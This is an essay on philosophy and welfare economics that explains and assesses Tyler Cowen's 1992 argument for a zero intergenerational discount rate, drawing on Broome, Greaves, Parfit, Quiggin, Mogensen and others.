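# Tyler Cowen's 1992 argument for a zero discount rate across generations

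## Discount rates and the question Cowen's chapter addressed

In 1992 the economist Tyler Cowen published a short chapter on how much the wellbeing of future generations should count. He argued that consequentialists, who judge whether an act is right by how good its consequences are, must give it the same weight as the wellbeing of people alive now. His main premise was the Pareto principle from welfare economics, which holds that two outcomes are equally good if everyone is indifferent between them, and that one is better if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the other. The principle contains no reference to time, and most economists accept it, including many who give later wellbeing less weight in their models.

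The chapter appeared in *Justice Between Age Groups and Generations*, a collection that Peter Laslett and James Fishkin edited for Yale University Press. The book's table of contents gives the title as "Consequentialism implies a zero rate of intergenerational discount". Some citations have "a zero intergenerational rate of discount" instead, and the philosopher John Broome (1992), in *Counting the cost of global warming*, cites a draft called "A positive argument for a zero rate of intergenerational discount". The preceding chapter in the book is "Against the social discount rate", which Cowen wrote with the philosopher Derek Parfit. Readers often confuse the two chapters, though their arguments differ. The account below takes the argument of Cowen's solo chapter from restatements by Broome, by the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2017) in *Discounting for Public Policy*, and by Cowen in later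 papers, not from the chapter's text.

### What a discount rate does

A social discount rate is the yearly rate at which a public decision-maker reduces the weight of future costs and benefits. A government that must decide whether to bury nuclear waste more deeply, say, pays now for safety that people will enjoy over centuries, and the rate tells it how much that later safety is worth in today's terms. The reduction compounds, so modest rates have enormous effects over long periods. Cowen (2007), in *Caring about the Distant Future*, worked out how many future benefits it takes to equal one present benefit:

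| Years ahead | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 17.4 |
| 50 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 11.4 | 117.3 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 19.2 | 131.5 | 13,780.6 |
| 500 | 144.7 | 2.6 million | 39.3 billion | 4.96 × 10²⁰ |

At a 5 percent discount rate, one benefit now equals about 131 such benefits in a century and 39 billion in 500 years. At that rate, a single death 200 years from now matters as much as 131 deaths 300 years from now. Cowen remarks that few people would agree with that.

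Whether the table is alarming depends on what the benefits are. If they are dollars, the table only shows compound interest. A dollar that earns 5 percent a year becomes $131.50 in a century, so it is reasonable to treat the two sums as equivalent. This reasoning doesn't apply to lives and wellbeing, because nobody can invest a unit of happiness today and get 131 units a century later.

Cowen's chapter depends on the distinction between discounting goods and pure time preference. *Discounting of goods* means giving future money or consumption less weight, for example because future people will be richer or because money can earn a return. *Pure time preference* means giving wellbeing less weight only because it comes later, regardless of risk or wealth. In his 1994 article *Discounting the Future*, Broome calls this "pure discounting" and observes that few economists defend it. Many include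 a rate for it in their models for generality, since they can set it to zero.

### The Ramsey equation

Economists separate the two kinds of discounting with an equation that goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey. Greaves derives it from the formula that most of the literature uses to measure how good a whole course of history is:

V = ∫ Δ(t) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt

At each time t there are N(t) people. Each consumes an amount c(t), which gives each of them wellbeing u(c(t)), and Δ(t) is the weight that wellbeing at that time receives. The integral adds up the weighted wellbeing over all times. (The formula ignores inequality between people living at the same time, which Greaves calls a far from innocuous simplification.)

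Now suppose a planner can give up k units of consumption today to gain one unit at time t. Write u′ for the wellbeing that one more unit of consumption adds. The sacrifice costs k · Δ(0) · u′(c(0)) and the gain is worth Δ(t) · u′(c(t)). The planner breaks even when the two are equal, that is, when

k = Δ(t) · u′(c(t)) / [Δ(0) · u′(c(0))].

The further off the benefit, the smaller this break-even sacrifice usually is, and the yearly rate at which it shrinks is the discount rate on consumption. It shrinks for two reasons, because Δ falls and because u′ falls as people grow richer, and the two rates add:

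r = δ + ηg

- r is the social discount rate, applied to consumption.
- δ is the rate of pure time preference, the yearly rate at which Δ falls.
- η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its power to add wellbeing as people get richer (formally, −c·u″/u′). If η is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of one more unit. If η is 2, it cuts that value to a quarter.
- g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per head.

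Only δ discounts future consumption simply because it comes later. The product ηg reflects differences in wealth, and the same reasoning favours a poor person over a rich one alive today. If the economy shrank for a century, g would be negative and the ηg term would increase the weight given to future consumption.

Cowen's claim affects only a small part of r, as one example shows. Greaves's *Discounting for climate change*, a draft of the same survey, lists the values that various authors have used in the equation. The economist William Nordhaus, writing on climate policy in 2008, used a δ of 1 percent, an η of 2 and a g of 2 percent, so that r = 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 percent. If Cowen is right and δ must be zero, r falls to 4 percent, and it still takes about 50 units of consumption in a hundred years to equal one today. With δ at 1 percent, a unit of wellbeing today counts as much as 2.7 units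 in a hundred years, whereas with δ at zero it counts the same whenever it occurs. A French official report of 2005, also on the list, combined a δ of zero with an overall rate of 4 percent. A finance ministry can therefore accept the claim in the title of Cowen's chapter and still discount money.

It also follows that settling δ would not settle the best-known dispute over discounting, between Nicholas Stern and Nordhaus over how much to spend on climate change. Greaves traces their disagreement almost entirely to their discount rates, which differ by 3.6 percentage points. Only 0.9 of those points come from δ, and the other 2.7 come from ηg, on which Cowen's argument has no bearing. Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change arrived at a rate of 1.4 percent, from a δ of 0.1, an η of 1 and a g of 1.3. Greaves notes that his δ of 0.1 represents the risk that humanity will not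 survive, so his pure time preference was already zero.

Not all governments set δ at zero. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the British finance ministry, describe an official rate of 3.5 percent, made up of 0.5 for δ, 2 for growth, and 1 for the risk of catastrophe. They recommend lowering the rate to 3 percent for ordinary projects of up to 30 years, but keeping δ at 0.5. They base this δ on expert opinion and the best available evidence, which they admit is thin, and they acknowledge that δ is zero on some views of welfare. A δ of 0.5 percent gives wellbeing a century from now about 61 percent of the weight of wellbeing today.

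Cowen's claim is also limited to weights across generations, as the word "intergenerational" in the title indicates. It leaves open how a person should treat the later years of a single life. In his 2007 paper, Cowen declines to decide whether it is rational to want a steak dinner sooner, but argues that either way, such impatience could not carry over to the unborn. Great-great-grandchildren will not receive their benefits for a long time, but they are not waiting for them. He therefore removes δ from the equation for the long run.

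### The joint chapter with Parfit

In their chapter "Against the social discount rate", Cowen and Parfit take up the reasons people give for discounting and reply that each, where it is a good reason, supports something other than a discount for time. Parfit had attacked such discounting before, for instance in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate* (Parfit 1981), a short piece drawn from a paper on energy policy.

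A planner who counts distant effects for less because predictions about them are more often wrong should discount for uncertainty, which does not grow at a fixed percentage a year. Cowen makes the same point in 2007, arguing that past a certain horizon the risk may hardly rise with time. Similarly, if future people will be better off, a benefit to them may matter less, but the reason is their wealth, and it does not apply to any who turn out poor. Another argument holds that a democratic government should discount because its voters care less about the far future, but this concerns whether a government may overrule its voters, not whether the voters are right. Cowen and Parfit also answer the argument from special relations, which holds that people may favour those close to them.

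The argument from opportunity cost has proved the hardest to dismiss. The opportunity cost of a project is what the same resources would have yielded in their best alternative use. Since capital is productive, using resources today deprives the future of more than those resources. Cowen and Parfit accept this but object to expressing it as a discount rate, which they think can mislead, and want planners to consider the costs directly. Parfit had given two reasons in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Some benefits, such as the enjoyment of a stretch of countryside, cannot be reinvested, so next year's enjoyment is worth no less than this year's. And the victims of some harms, such as deformities caused by a pollutant, are never compensated. Cowen and Parfit add in their chapter that the return on capital itself depends on how much a society chooses to save, so a planner cannot treat it as a fixed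 fact that justifies the rate.

Arguing by elimination is weak against someone who grants every one of these replies but still insists that later wellbeing simply counts for less. Against that person, the joint chapter mainly appeals to intuition, using the example of a 21-year-old who learns that she is about to die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert. Cowen's own chapter offers a positive argument. According to the lawyers Samida and Weisbach (2007), in *Paretian Intergenerational Discounting*, it derives the zero rate from four axioms, one of them the first half of the Pareto principle, so anyone who wants a positive δ has to say which premise is false. A reader who rejects consequentialism or the Pareto principle can dismiss this proof, but the replies in the joint chapter depend on neither.

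### The Pareto case for discounting resources

Samida and Weisbach themselves draw what looks like the opposite conclusion from the same principle. They argue that any moral theory that accepts it *requires* discounting. They imagine a project that costs $1 million today and brings $100 million in 100 years, a yearly return of about 4.7 percent. If the market pays 5 percent, the project fails a discounted cost-benefit test, because the $100 million has a present value of about $760,000.

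Without discounting, the project looks very good because it returns $100 for every dollar spent. But the present generation could instead invest $760,000 in the market, which would still give people in a hundred years their $100 million and leave $240,000 for people today. Or it could invest the whole million and leave future people about $131 million. Either way, one generation gains and neither loses, so the project is the worse choice under the Pareto principle. Samida and Weisbach add that future people would vote for the investment if they could be asked.

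The argument is sound within its scope, but it does not undermine Cowen's. It compares two ways of delivering *resources* to the same future people. The investment is better as long as their wellbeing has any positive weight, so the comparison provides no evidence about δ. Samida and Weisbach assume that δ is zero. They also apply the Pareto principle to whole generations, allowing that particular people within a generation may lose, whereas Cowen applies it to individuals.

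Equal concern for each generation can even require discounting goods. Samida and Weisbach borrow a case from the legal scholar Richard Revesz, in which two generations, fifty years apart, must share 100 units. A 50–50 split would favor the second generation if resources grow at 3 percent a year, because its 50 units would grow to about 220 by the time it is born. To leave both equally well off, the first generation should take roughly 80 units and invest the rest.

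The argument does require somebody to make the investment. Greaves distinguishes whether a project is better than consuming the money now from whether it is better than the best alternative investment. With a δ of zero and the French figures for growth, r is 4 percent, so the $100 million project is better than consumption but worse than a 5 percent investment. If a government turns the project down and then spends the million on itself, future generations get nothing and the Pareto improvement does not happen.

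The economist Robert Lind raised a version of this worry, arguing that nobody knows how to make the generations in between reinvest a fund for two centuries instead of spending it. Samida and Weisbach answer that those generations could equally well burn the oil their ancestors conserved, so the danger gives no general reason to prefer low-return projects. That seems right as a general answer, though particular projects may be harder to raid than a fund. They concede that projects benefiting future foreigners are a hard case, because a national tax system cannot easily reach those people. Kysar, replying in the same law-review symposium, rejects Samida and Weisbach's reliance on compensating transfers between generations and finds discounting problematic even for ordinary resources.

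These disputes are all about money and institutions. On wellbeing, Samida and Weisbach say that Cowen asks only for each generation to have equal weight, "a result entirely consistent with the approach taken here". Cowen set out to prove that generations should have equal weight, while Samida and Weisbach adopt it because much of the debate already presupposes it and because it is "likely to be the least objectionable choice".

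## Cowen's argument from the Pareto principle

Most defenders of a zero δ have stated the view with little or no argument, and Broome collects examples. Frank Ramsey called discounting "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of imagination. The economist Robert Solow wrote that there is "no excuse for treating generations unequally".

The philosopher John Rawls argued that anyone who discounts for time lets people living at different dates weigh one another's claims differently, and that people who did not know when they would live would never agree to this. Broome thinks this is a mistake, because a constant rate applied throughout history gives a single ranking of outcomes that every generation could accept. Each generation would count for a little less than the one before. Cowen's argument also works against someone who discounts this way, because it rests on a comparison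 in which only one person has anything at stake.

### The premises

The chapter is only seven pages long, though Broome describes its argument as more elaborate than his own version and "buttressed against various objections". The core of it, as he and Greaves report it, can be set out like this:

1. What a decision-maker ought to do depends on how good the outcomes are (consequentialism).
2. If everyone is indifferent between two outcomes, they are equally good. If someone prefers one and nobody prefers the other, the preferred one is better (the Pareto principle).
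3. The same person could live earlier or later without any change in anyone else's wellbeing.
4. People who would be equally well off in two outcomes are indifferent between them, and people who would be better off in one of them prefer it.
5. The weight of a person's wellbeing may depend on when she lives, but not on who she is.

*Conclusion:* wellbeing has the same weight at every date, so δ is zero.

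These premises are a reconstruction, and they may not match one for one the four axioms that Samida and Weisbach count in the chapter.

The argument fails without the premise about weights, because the Pareto principle provides no way to weigh one person's gain against another person's loss, which is the purpose of a discount rate. Broome writes that the principle conflicts with unequal weights, provided the weights depend on people's positions and not on their individual identities. A planner who gave one particular woman half weight in whatever century she lived would not violate the principle. In the standard formula, however, the weight Δ(t) depends only on the date, so whatever we learn about it by moving one life through time holds for everybody who lives at those dates.

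The argument needs consequentialism to get from a ranking of outcomes to a policy. Broome points out that even if good is impartial between dates, a generation need not *act* impartially unless it ought to do what is best. Someone who rejects consequentialism can accept everything else on the list and still act in favour of her own generation.

The argument also requires the same person to exist in both outcomes. If a later birth always meant a different child, the delay would make nobody better or worse off, and the Pareto principle would not apply. Broome notes that clinics can now store viable embryos, so it is practically possible to choose when a person is born.

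### Sarah's two possible lives

Greaves illustrates the argument with a woman called Sarah, who could live in this century or the next and would be slightly better off in the next. Suppose, for example, that her lifetime wellbeing would be 100 if she lived now and 110 if she lived a century later, and that nobody else would be affected. Sarah prefers the later life and nobody prefers the earlier one, so by the Pareto principle the later life is the better outcome.

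Now apply a δ of 1 percent. Over a hundred years the discount divides wellbeing by about 2.7, so the later life counts for 110 / 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 41. The planner compares 100 with 41 and chooses the earlier life, which makes Sarah worse off and nobody better off. (Spreading her wellbeing evenly over eighty years would change the totals but not the comparison, since the delay divides every year of it by the same 2.7.)

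A lower rate does not remove the conflict. The planner goes against Sarah's preference whenever (1 + δ)ᵀ is greater than 1.1, where T is the delay in years:

| δ per year | Delay after which the planner prefers the worse life |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 10 years |
| 0.1% | about 95 years |
| 0.01% | about 950 years |

Any positive discount rate, however small, makes the planner reject a better life if it comes late enough. The delay can be short if the two lives are close in quality. At 1 percent, a delay of one year makes the planner reject a life that is half a percent better. If the two lives are equal, everyone is indifferent, so the outcomes are equally good by the first half of the principle, but any positive δ wrongly ranks the earlier one higher. Broome uses this case of equal lives, and Cowen presumably did too, since the axiom Samida and Weisbach mention is the first half of the principle.

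Negative rates fail in the same way. If Sarah would instead have 110 now and 100 in a century, and δ is minus 1 percent, the later life counts for about 273, so the planner postpones her life at her expense. Only a rate of zero avoids both errors.

Discounting for the risk of extinction is different because the risk changes Sarah's own prospects. If humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of dying out each year, she has about a 90.5 percent chance of getting her later life. If never living counts as zero, her expected wellbeing from waiting is about 99.5, slightly less than the 100 she would have now, so a planner who chooses the earlier life does what is best for her. Broome likewise keeps the risk of extinction out of δ and accounts for it separately. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, treat everyone who comes to exist equally and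 weight future generations only by the probability that they will exist.

The example shows the conflict clearly partly because the standard formula only adds up wellbeing. Broome mentions in a note that other features of a value function could hide the conflict. If the planner also dislikes inequality within a generation, and Sarah's presence would make the current one more unequal, the added inequality might cancel the effect of the discount. He thinks a more complicated example would still reveal the conflict.

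Dates can make a difference even when δ is zero. One formula Broome considers has a zero δ and adds up the average wellbeing of each generation. If a later generation is twice as large as an earlier one, a benefit to one of its members raises its average by half as much, so the benefit counts for half as much in the total. Moving a life from a large generation to a small one can then change the total even if the person is just as well off. The reasoning about Sarah therefore rules out this formula as well as a positive δ.

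### The neighbor who moves to India

Broome makes the same argument about distance. Many people think we should give more weight to our neighbors than to strangers abroad. Suppose a value function gives less weight to the wellbeing of people abroad, and a neighbor moves to India, where she is exactly as well off as before. Nobody else gains or loses. Her wellbeing now has less weight, so according to this function her move makes the world worse, even though it makes no one worse off.

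His other example concerns inequality, which people commonly regard as worse within a nation than between nations. In the example, one nation is richer than another, and everyone within each nation is equally well off. One person then moves from the richer nation to the poorer one and keeps her standard of living. Her move turns inequality between nations into inequality within one, so the world is worse according to a value function that reflects the common view, although again no one is worse off.

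The India case is a strong objection to weights that depend on location. It is a weaker objection to loyalty to particular people, since someone who gives extra weight to a friend can keep doing so after the friend emigrates. Discounting for time, at least in the standard formula, is like weighting by location because it does not depend on who the person is or how anyone is related to her.

Broome finds a similar argument implicit in earlier work by the economist Peter Hammond. In *Consequentialist demographic norms and parenting rights*, Hammond (1988) studied choices that affect which people will exist, and derived classical utilitarianism from conditions that include the ethical irrelevance of distant ancestors. The connection to Sarah's case is clearer in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, where Hammond (1992) requires that when a decision affects only one person,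 society should choose whatever would be right for that person considered alone. The choice of Sarah's birth date affects only Sarah, so a planner who follows this rule must give her the better life, whatever its date.

### Preferences before birth

When the argument is stated in terms of preferences, its weak point is that Sarah apparently has to prefer one birth date to another before she exists. Broome finds this "a little hard to conceive". He says Cowen suggests ways round the difficulty, which Broome does not describe, but that it is simpler not to rely on preferences.

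He therefore replaces the Pareto principle with what he calls the principle of personal good, according to which the goodness of an outcome depends only on how well off people are. If Sarah would be equally well off at either date, and so would everyone else, the outcomes are equally good. The argument then no longer depends on the premise connecting wellbeing with preference, or on anyone having preferences before birth. Hammond's 1992 paper takes a comparable step. It defines a person's welfare as whatever ought to guide decisions that affect only her, and treats the relevance of her preferences as a further ethical question.

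Many economists accept the Pareto principle because it defers to what people want and needs no theory of what is good for them, and they could reject Broome's version for that reason. But rejecting it would be hard to reconcile with discounting *wellbeing*, because anyone who multiplies u(c(t)) by a weight already has a measure of how well off people are at different dates, including people who don't yet exist.

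Broome thinks his principle has as much intuitive appeal as Pareto's. He still suspends judgment on the argument, because a committed discounter may be willing to give up the principle. He tested the principle on the cases of the neighbor and the two nations, but they did not settle the matter for him.

### Nobody waits to be born

Another worry about Sarah's supposed preference is that she might want to live sooner, just as people often want good things sooner. She might then prefer 100 now to 110 in a century, and the Pareto principle would support the earlier life. Cowen (2001), in the draft paper *What is the Correct Intergenerational Discount Rate?*, replies with what he calls the No Waiting Argument. He writes that it makes little sense for a person alive today to claim to be worse off than a medieval peasant for having had to wait longer to enjoy life. This is an earlier version of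 his 2007 point that the unborn are not waiting for their benefits.

Cowen distinguishes a weak form of the argument, that impatience gives no reason to discount across lives, from a strong form, that people have a zero rate of time preference for the years before their birth. He also writes at one point that people have *no well-defined* preferences over that period, which is a different claim and matters for the 1992 argument. The Pareto principle applies if Sarah is indifferent about the delay as such, but it does not apply if she has no preference of any kind, because then not everyone is indifferent. The argument from preferences needs the strong form, while Broome's version needs neither.

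### Nuclear waste and old-age insurance

In the 2001 draft, Cowen uses the No Waiting Argument to try to show that δ should be zero within a life as well as across generations, which he had not attempted with the Pareto argument. He compares two policies as seen from the year 2000. Safer disposal of nuclear waste will bring 100 units of wellbeing in 2020 to someone who will be born in 2010. Old-age insurance will bring 110 units, also in 2020, to someone already alive in 2000.

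Suppose a planner discounts for years of waiting within a life but not for years before birth. The insurance then gets twenty years of discounting and the waste disposal only ten. Cowen leaves the rate open. At 2 percent, the policies are worth the following, depending on when the planner evaluates them:

| Year of evaluation | Old-age insurance | Waste disposal |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 74.0 | 82.0 |
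| 2005 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| 2010 | 90.2 | 82.0 |
| 2020 | 110.0 | 100.0 |

In 2000 the planner prefers the waste disposal, which is odd because both benefits arrive in the same year and the insurance brings the larger one. During 2005 the preference reverses, although the planner has learned nothing new and could have foreseen the change from the start. With these figures, the reversal happens at any discount rate above about 0.96 percent a year.

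Greaves distinguishes two kinds of inconsistency over time. In the milder kind, people foresee that they will regret a choice once it is too late to change it. In the more serious kind, they foresee that they will try to undo the choice before it takes effect. The reversal in Cowen's example can be of the more serious kind, because in 2006 both benefits are still fourteen years away, and a planner who can still switch the money to insurance will want to do so.

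The reversal disappears if the planner uses one rate throughout. At 2 percent for all twenty years, the insurance is worth 74 and the waste disposal 67. At zero, they are worth 110 and 100. Time consistency alone does not favour zero, and someone who starts from impatience within a life could use it to argue for discounting across generations too. The No Waiting Argument blocks this move. Cowen concludes that we must reject the No Waiting Argument, time consistency, or positive discounting of wellbeing. He rejects the discounting, but calls the case for doing so *prima facie* rather than conclusive.

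Cowen argues that people's behaviour can't settle whether the discount rate within a life is zero. When people choose goods now over goods later, an economist can always explain the choice by saying that the goods would add more to their wellbeing now. Discounting the wellbeing itself adds nothing to the explanation, so Cowen drops it by Occam's razor. This answers the objection that people are observably impatient, but it doesn't prove that they have no pure time preference, since on his account the data fit either description.

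A critic can resist Cowen at the No Waiting Argument without believing that the unborn are impatient. She may hold that later wellbeing matters less, whoever has it and whether or not anyone waits for it. The No Waiting Argument removes a reason for a positive δ that she never relied on, so Cowen needs the Pareto principle to answer her. The draft ends more cautiously than the 1992 chapter's title suggests. Cowen writes there that his findings do not show zero to be "necessarily correct", and that the choice of rate usually requires more ethical assumptions than standard welfare economics contains.

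Another critic could keep all three of the things Cowen thinks incompatible by discounting each person's wellbeing to her own birth instead of to the year of the decision. If the insured person is 70 in 2020, her 110 units count for about 27.5 at 2 percent, while the ten-year-old's 100 units count for 82. These figures are the same whether the planner decides in 2000, 2005 or 2020, so she never changes her mind. Because a delay before birth makes no difference, Sarah's later life still ranks higher as long as her wellbeing follows the same pattern over her life. The planner has to choose a smaller benefit over a larger one arriving in the same year, which Cowen finds disturbing, and favour the young heavily. But she is consistent over time, so consistency does not require the two rates to be equal.

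Cowen later gave up the zero rate within a life. In a conversation with the economist Russ Roberts, quoted in the blog post *Tyler Cowen's Philosophical Opus*, he accepts "positive time preference within a life" and insists on a zero rate only between generations.

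## Ways to resist the argument, and the replies

### Denying the Pareto principle where birth dates differ

A committed discounter can give up the Pareto principle, or Broome's version of it, and call Sarah's earlier life the better outcome. Broome suspends judgment because of this possibility. The discounter isn't contradicting herself, so anyone who wants to persuade her would have to defend the principle on grounds she shares.

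The discounter also has to treat dates as mattering in their own right. In *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (1995), Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson studied how to rank outcomes that differ in population size, length of life and dates of birth. They proved that welfarism, the view that the goodness of an outcome depends only on people's wellbeing, rules out social discounting. In *Birth-Date Dependent Population Ethics* (1997), they allowed birth dates to count alongside wellbeing, which requires a weaker Pareto principle.

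The natural way to weaken the Pareto principle is to apply it only when each person has the same birth date in both outcomes. The weaker principle still covers tax reforms and trade deals, which don't change when anybody was born, but it excludes Sarah's case. However, the original principle is attractive because somebody gains and nobody loses, which has nothing to do with birth dates. Someone who discounts for distance could similarly apply the principle only when nobody moves house, which would exclude the case of the neighbor who goes to India. Unless the discounter can explain why birth dates should be treated differently from addresses, the weaker principle only restates her view.

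Even the weaker principle conflicts with the formula economists normally use, because the formula discounts wellbeing by the date it occurs and so distorts choices within a single life. Suppose a woman can have either 100 units of wellbeing at age 20 or 110 at age 70, and her life goes better the more total wellbeing it contains. With a δ of 1 percent, a planner deciding when she is 20 counts the later benefit as 67 and gives her the smaller one. Her birth date is the same either way, so this choice violates the weaker principle too. To avoid this, a planner who discounts has to discount each life as a whole, by its date of birth.

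### Generations that overlap

If whole lives count for less the later they begin, people who are alive at the same time count unequally. The economist John Quiggin (2012), in *“Future generations” are already here*, considers this a "knockdown argument" against discounting future utility. In his example, with a δ of 3 percent and 25 years between generations, the lifetime wellbeing of people aged 50 or more counts twice as much as that of their children and four times as much as that of their grandchildren, all of whom may be alive today.

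His paper *Equity between overlapping generations* turns the point into a proof. Suppose that at every date, everyone alive counts equally. A woman born in 2000 may overlap with a man born in 2060, and he with a girl born in 2120. The woman counts as much as the man, and the man as much as the girl, so the woman and the girl count equally even if their lives never overlap. The chain continues for as long as there are people. Given the Pareto principle, transitivity and an independence condition, δ must be zero.

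This reply works well against anyone who wants to favour present people over the unborn while treating all present people alike, because they can't find a date that separates the two groups. It is weaker against someone willing to favour older people over younger ones. At the British government's δ of 0.5 percent, a person counts only about 28 percent more than someone born fifty years later, and a discounter might accept that.

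Eden (2023), in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, raises a different problem, that Quiggin's result depends heavily on people not discounting their own future. In her simplest example, people live for two periods and consume the same amount in each.

- M is the extra consumption for a young person that is as good as one extra unit for an old person alive at the same time.
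- R is the number of extra units a person must receive when old to make up for losing one when young.

One unit for an old person today is as good as M units for a young person today, which are as good as R × M units for that same young person once she is old. If r is the rate at which the planner discounts the consumption of the next generation's old people, then

1 + r = R × M.

A planner who treats the young and the old alike sets M at 1, and one who ignores birth dates sets r at zero. A planner who does both must set R at 1. Impatient people have an R above 1, so the planner would violate the Pareto principle by sometimes making a person wait for a slightly larger benefit when that person would rather have the smaller one now and nobody else is affected.

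A planner who respects impatience must therefore favour either earlier generations or the young. Eden calculates that if people discount their own future at 4 percent, η is 1, and the rate between generations is zero, the best policy gives 80-year-olds about a tenth of what 20-year-olds consume. Discounting generations at 4 percent too would make consumption equal across ages, but it would disadvantage people in the future.

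Cowen's later position combines positive time preference within a life with zero time preference between generations, which produces this result. He could avoid it by returning to the view in his 2001 draft that impatience for goods is not evidence that people discount wellbeing itself.

He could also accept the result and deny that it is unfair. *Discounting and impatience with overlapping generations*, a post on the blog where Quiggin published his argument, allows that people may want to consume more when they are young, but argues that treating everyone now alive equally still requires them to leave their children enough to reach the same lifetime utility. On that view, equality applies to whole lives, and an 80-year-old who consumes little has no complaint if she consumed a lot at 20. People who are already old when the policy begins do have a complaint, because they lose consumption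 without having had the extra when they were young.

### From one person to many people

Sarah's case compares a person with herself, but nearly every real policy, such as a carbon tax, involves tradeoffs between different people. Applying the conclusion about Sarah to the tax requires Cowen's premise that weights do not depend on who a person is.

Let w(i, t) be the weight of person i's wellbeing if she lives at date t. Moving one person through time shows that w(i, t) = w(i, s) for any two dates t and s, so her weight does not depend on when she lives. But this does not show that different people have the same weight. A planner could give everyone now alive a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0.37, and keep those weights if anyone's dates changed, without violating the principle.

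Under Cowen's premise, w(i, t) = Δ(t) for everyone, so one case is enough to show that two dates have the same weight. Suppose a clinic could implant an embryo this year or next year, and the child's life would be equally good either way. Then Δ must be the same in both years. One such case for each pair of neighboring years makes Δ constant throughout history. The argument only needs to move each birth by one year, so it is no objection that someone born in 2300 could not have been born today.

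The planner with the weights of 1 and 0.37 rejects Cowen's premise, and nothing in his argument refutes her. But her weights are hardly a discount rate. They drop once, between people who exist and people who don't yet, and after that a person born in 2050 counts as much as one born in 5050. She also doesn't know who the later people will be until she has chosen a policy, because large policies change who meets whom and therefore who is born, which Parfit called the non-identity problem. And her weights won't last, because a planner who uses the same rule in 2100 will put different people in the favoured group.

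### Rankings that differ between generations

Broome calls a ranking *generation relative* if it depends on which generation does the ranking, and *generation neutral* if every generation shares the same ranking. A neutral ranking need not be impartial, which would require counting every generation equally. For example, the constant discount that Broome defended against Rawls is neutral but not impartial.

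Such a discount is harder to accept when we look backwards. If each generation counts for a little less than the one before, we must count for less than our ancestors. Broome's example is Shakespeare, who seems to have thought literary immortality a great benefit to an author. If he was right, we can still benefit him by spreading his fame. With a δ of 1 percent, a unit of wellbeing four centuries ago counts about 54 times as much as one today, so promoting Shakespeare would be far more important than most things we could do for ourselves. Broome concludes that anyone who discounts would more plausibly discount in both directions and give her own generation the greatest weight, which would make her ranking generation relative.

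Cowen claims in the title of his chapter that consequentialism implies a zero rate. But a consequentialist need only hold that people ought to do what is best, and Broome is not convinced that what is best must be the same for every agent. If it can differ, each generation could maximize the good as ranked from its own position, and consequentialism alone would not make its discount rate zero. Some philosophers build impartiality into the definition of consequentialism. Broome quotes Samuel Scheffler, who says consequentialists judge outcomes from a standpoint that "gives equal weight to the interests of everyone". The title is true on that definition, but Cowen hardly needed the Pareto principle to prove it. On the broader definition, the title is too strong, and his argument depends mostly on the Pareto principle.

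The same ambiguity affects the formula for V. Kelleher argues in *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics* (2017) that philosophers have imposed on economists a commitment they need not accept. According to a later paper on partiality, his point is that philosophers assume the formula must measure value in a way that is the same for everyone. If it can instead express what a particular generation has reason to care about, arguments about impartial value don't settle δ. Kelleher thinks pure time preference may be defensible in some circumstances, but he ends with an argument that, if sound, would be decisive against its usual form.

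But making rankings relative to each generation is not enough to defend δ, because we can apply the Pareto principle to each generation's ranking separately. If our ranking gives wellbeing in 2126 less weight than wellbeing today simply because of the date, it will still place a worse early life above a better late one for the same person. A generation-relative ranking satisfies the Pareto principle only if its weights depend on the person rather than the date.

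### Partiality towards nearer generations

A person's family ties don't depend on when they are born. If a clinic implants a couple's embryo next year instead of this year, the child is theirs either way, so a planner who gives extra weight to her own relatives has no reason to prefer the earlier birth. Cowen's argument doesn't count against this kind of weighting.

In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* (2019), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen bases a defence of pure time preference on our ties to relatives. We may favour our children over strangers, our grandchildren somewhat less, and so on. Later descendants are usually more distant relatives, so time is a rough measure of kinship. Mogensen notes that this does not give later people a lower moral status, just as caring more about his wife than about anyone else doesn't commit him to thinking that everybody ought to.

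Parfit had already granted that special relationships might justify some discounting, but he set two limits. First, we owe something even to complete strangers, so the weight we give our descendants cannot shrink towards zero, as it does under a constant rate. Second, special relationships make no difference when the harm is grave. A government may generally put its own citizens first, but it may not move its nuclear tests to the Indian Ocean so that the fallout kills foreigners instead. Broome found this convincing and applied it to greenhouse gases.

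Mogensen disputes the limit on harms. In one thought experiment, a bystander can turn a runaway trolley away from five people onto a track where it will kill one. Most people would see a much stronger reason not to turn it if that one person were the bystander's child, so relationships seem to affect the ethics of harming. But the example shows only that we have an extra duty not to kill our children, not that we may turn a trolley away from our child and onto a stranger, which is closer to what Parfit's government does.

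He largely agrees with Parfit on the other limit. Discounting at 1.5 percent a year for 500 years gives a descendant about 1/1,710 of the weight of someone alive now. A person who accepts that should also value one of her own people above 1,710 living strangers, which strikes him as excessive clan loyalty. He suggests that the weight should never fall below 1/500. At 1.5 percent, the weight would reach that level after about 417 years, and δ would have to be zero from then on.

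Kinship also gives a Norwegian no reason to favour a Bangladeshi alive today over one born in 2100, since neither is her relative. Mogensen responds by considering humanity as a whole. Suppose two mothers can save two of three drowning people, but only by working together. Each has a child in the water, and the third person is a stranger to both. *Together* they have most reason to save the two children, although neither mother has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger. Similarly, everyone alive today might together have a reason to favour the next generation, which consists of their children. Mogensen leaves open how a group acquires such reasons, and this gap is serious because the group is not itself anybody's parent.

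Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends a bolder view that he calls Robust Temporalism, which holds that closeness in time itself strengthens some duties, whether or not the people are related. He imagines someone in a bunker who can stop only one of two missiles, one that will kill 5,000 people in five days and another that will kill 6,000 in seventy years. Many of the people he has asked would save the 5,000. A δ of only about 0.26 percent would be enough to justify that choice.

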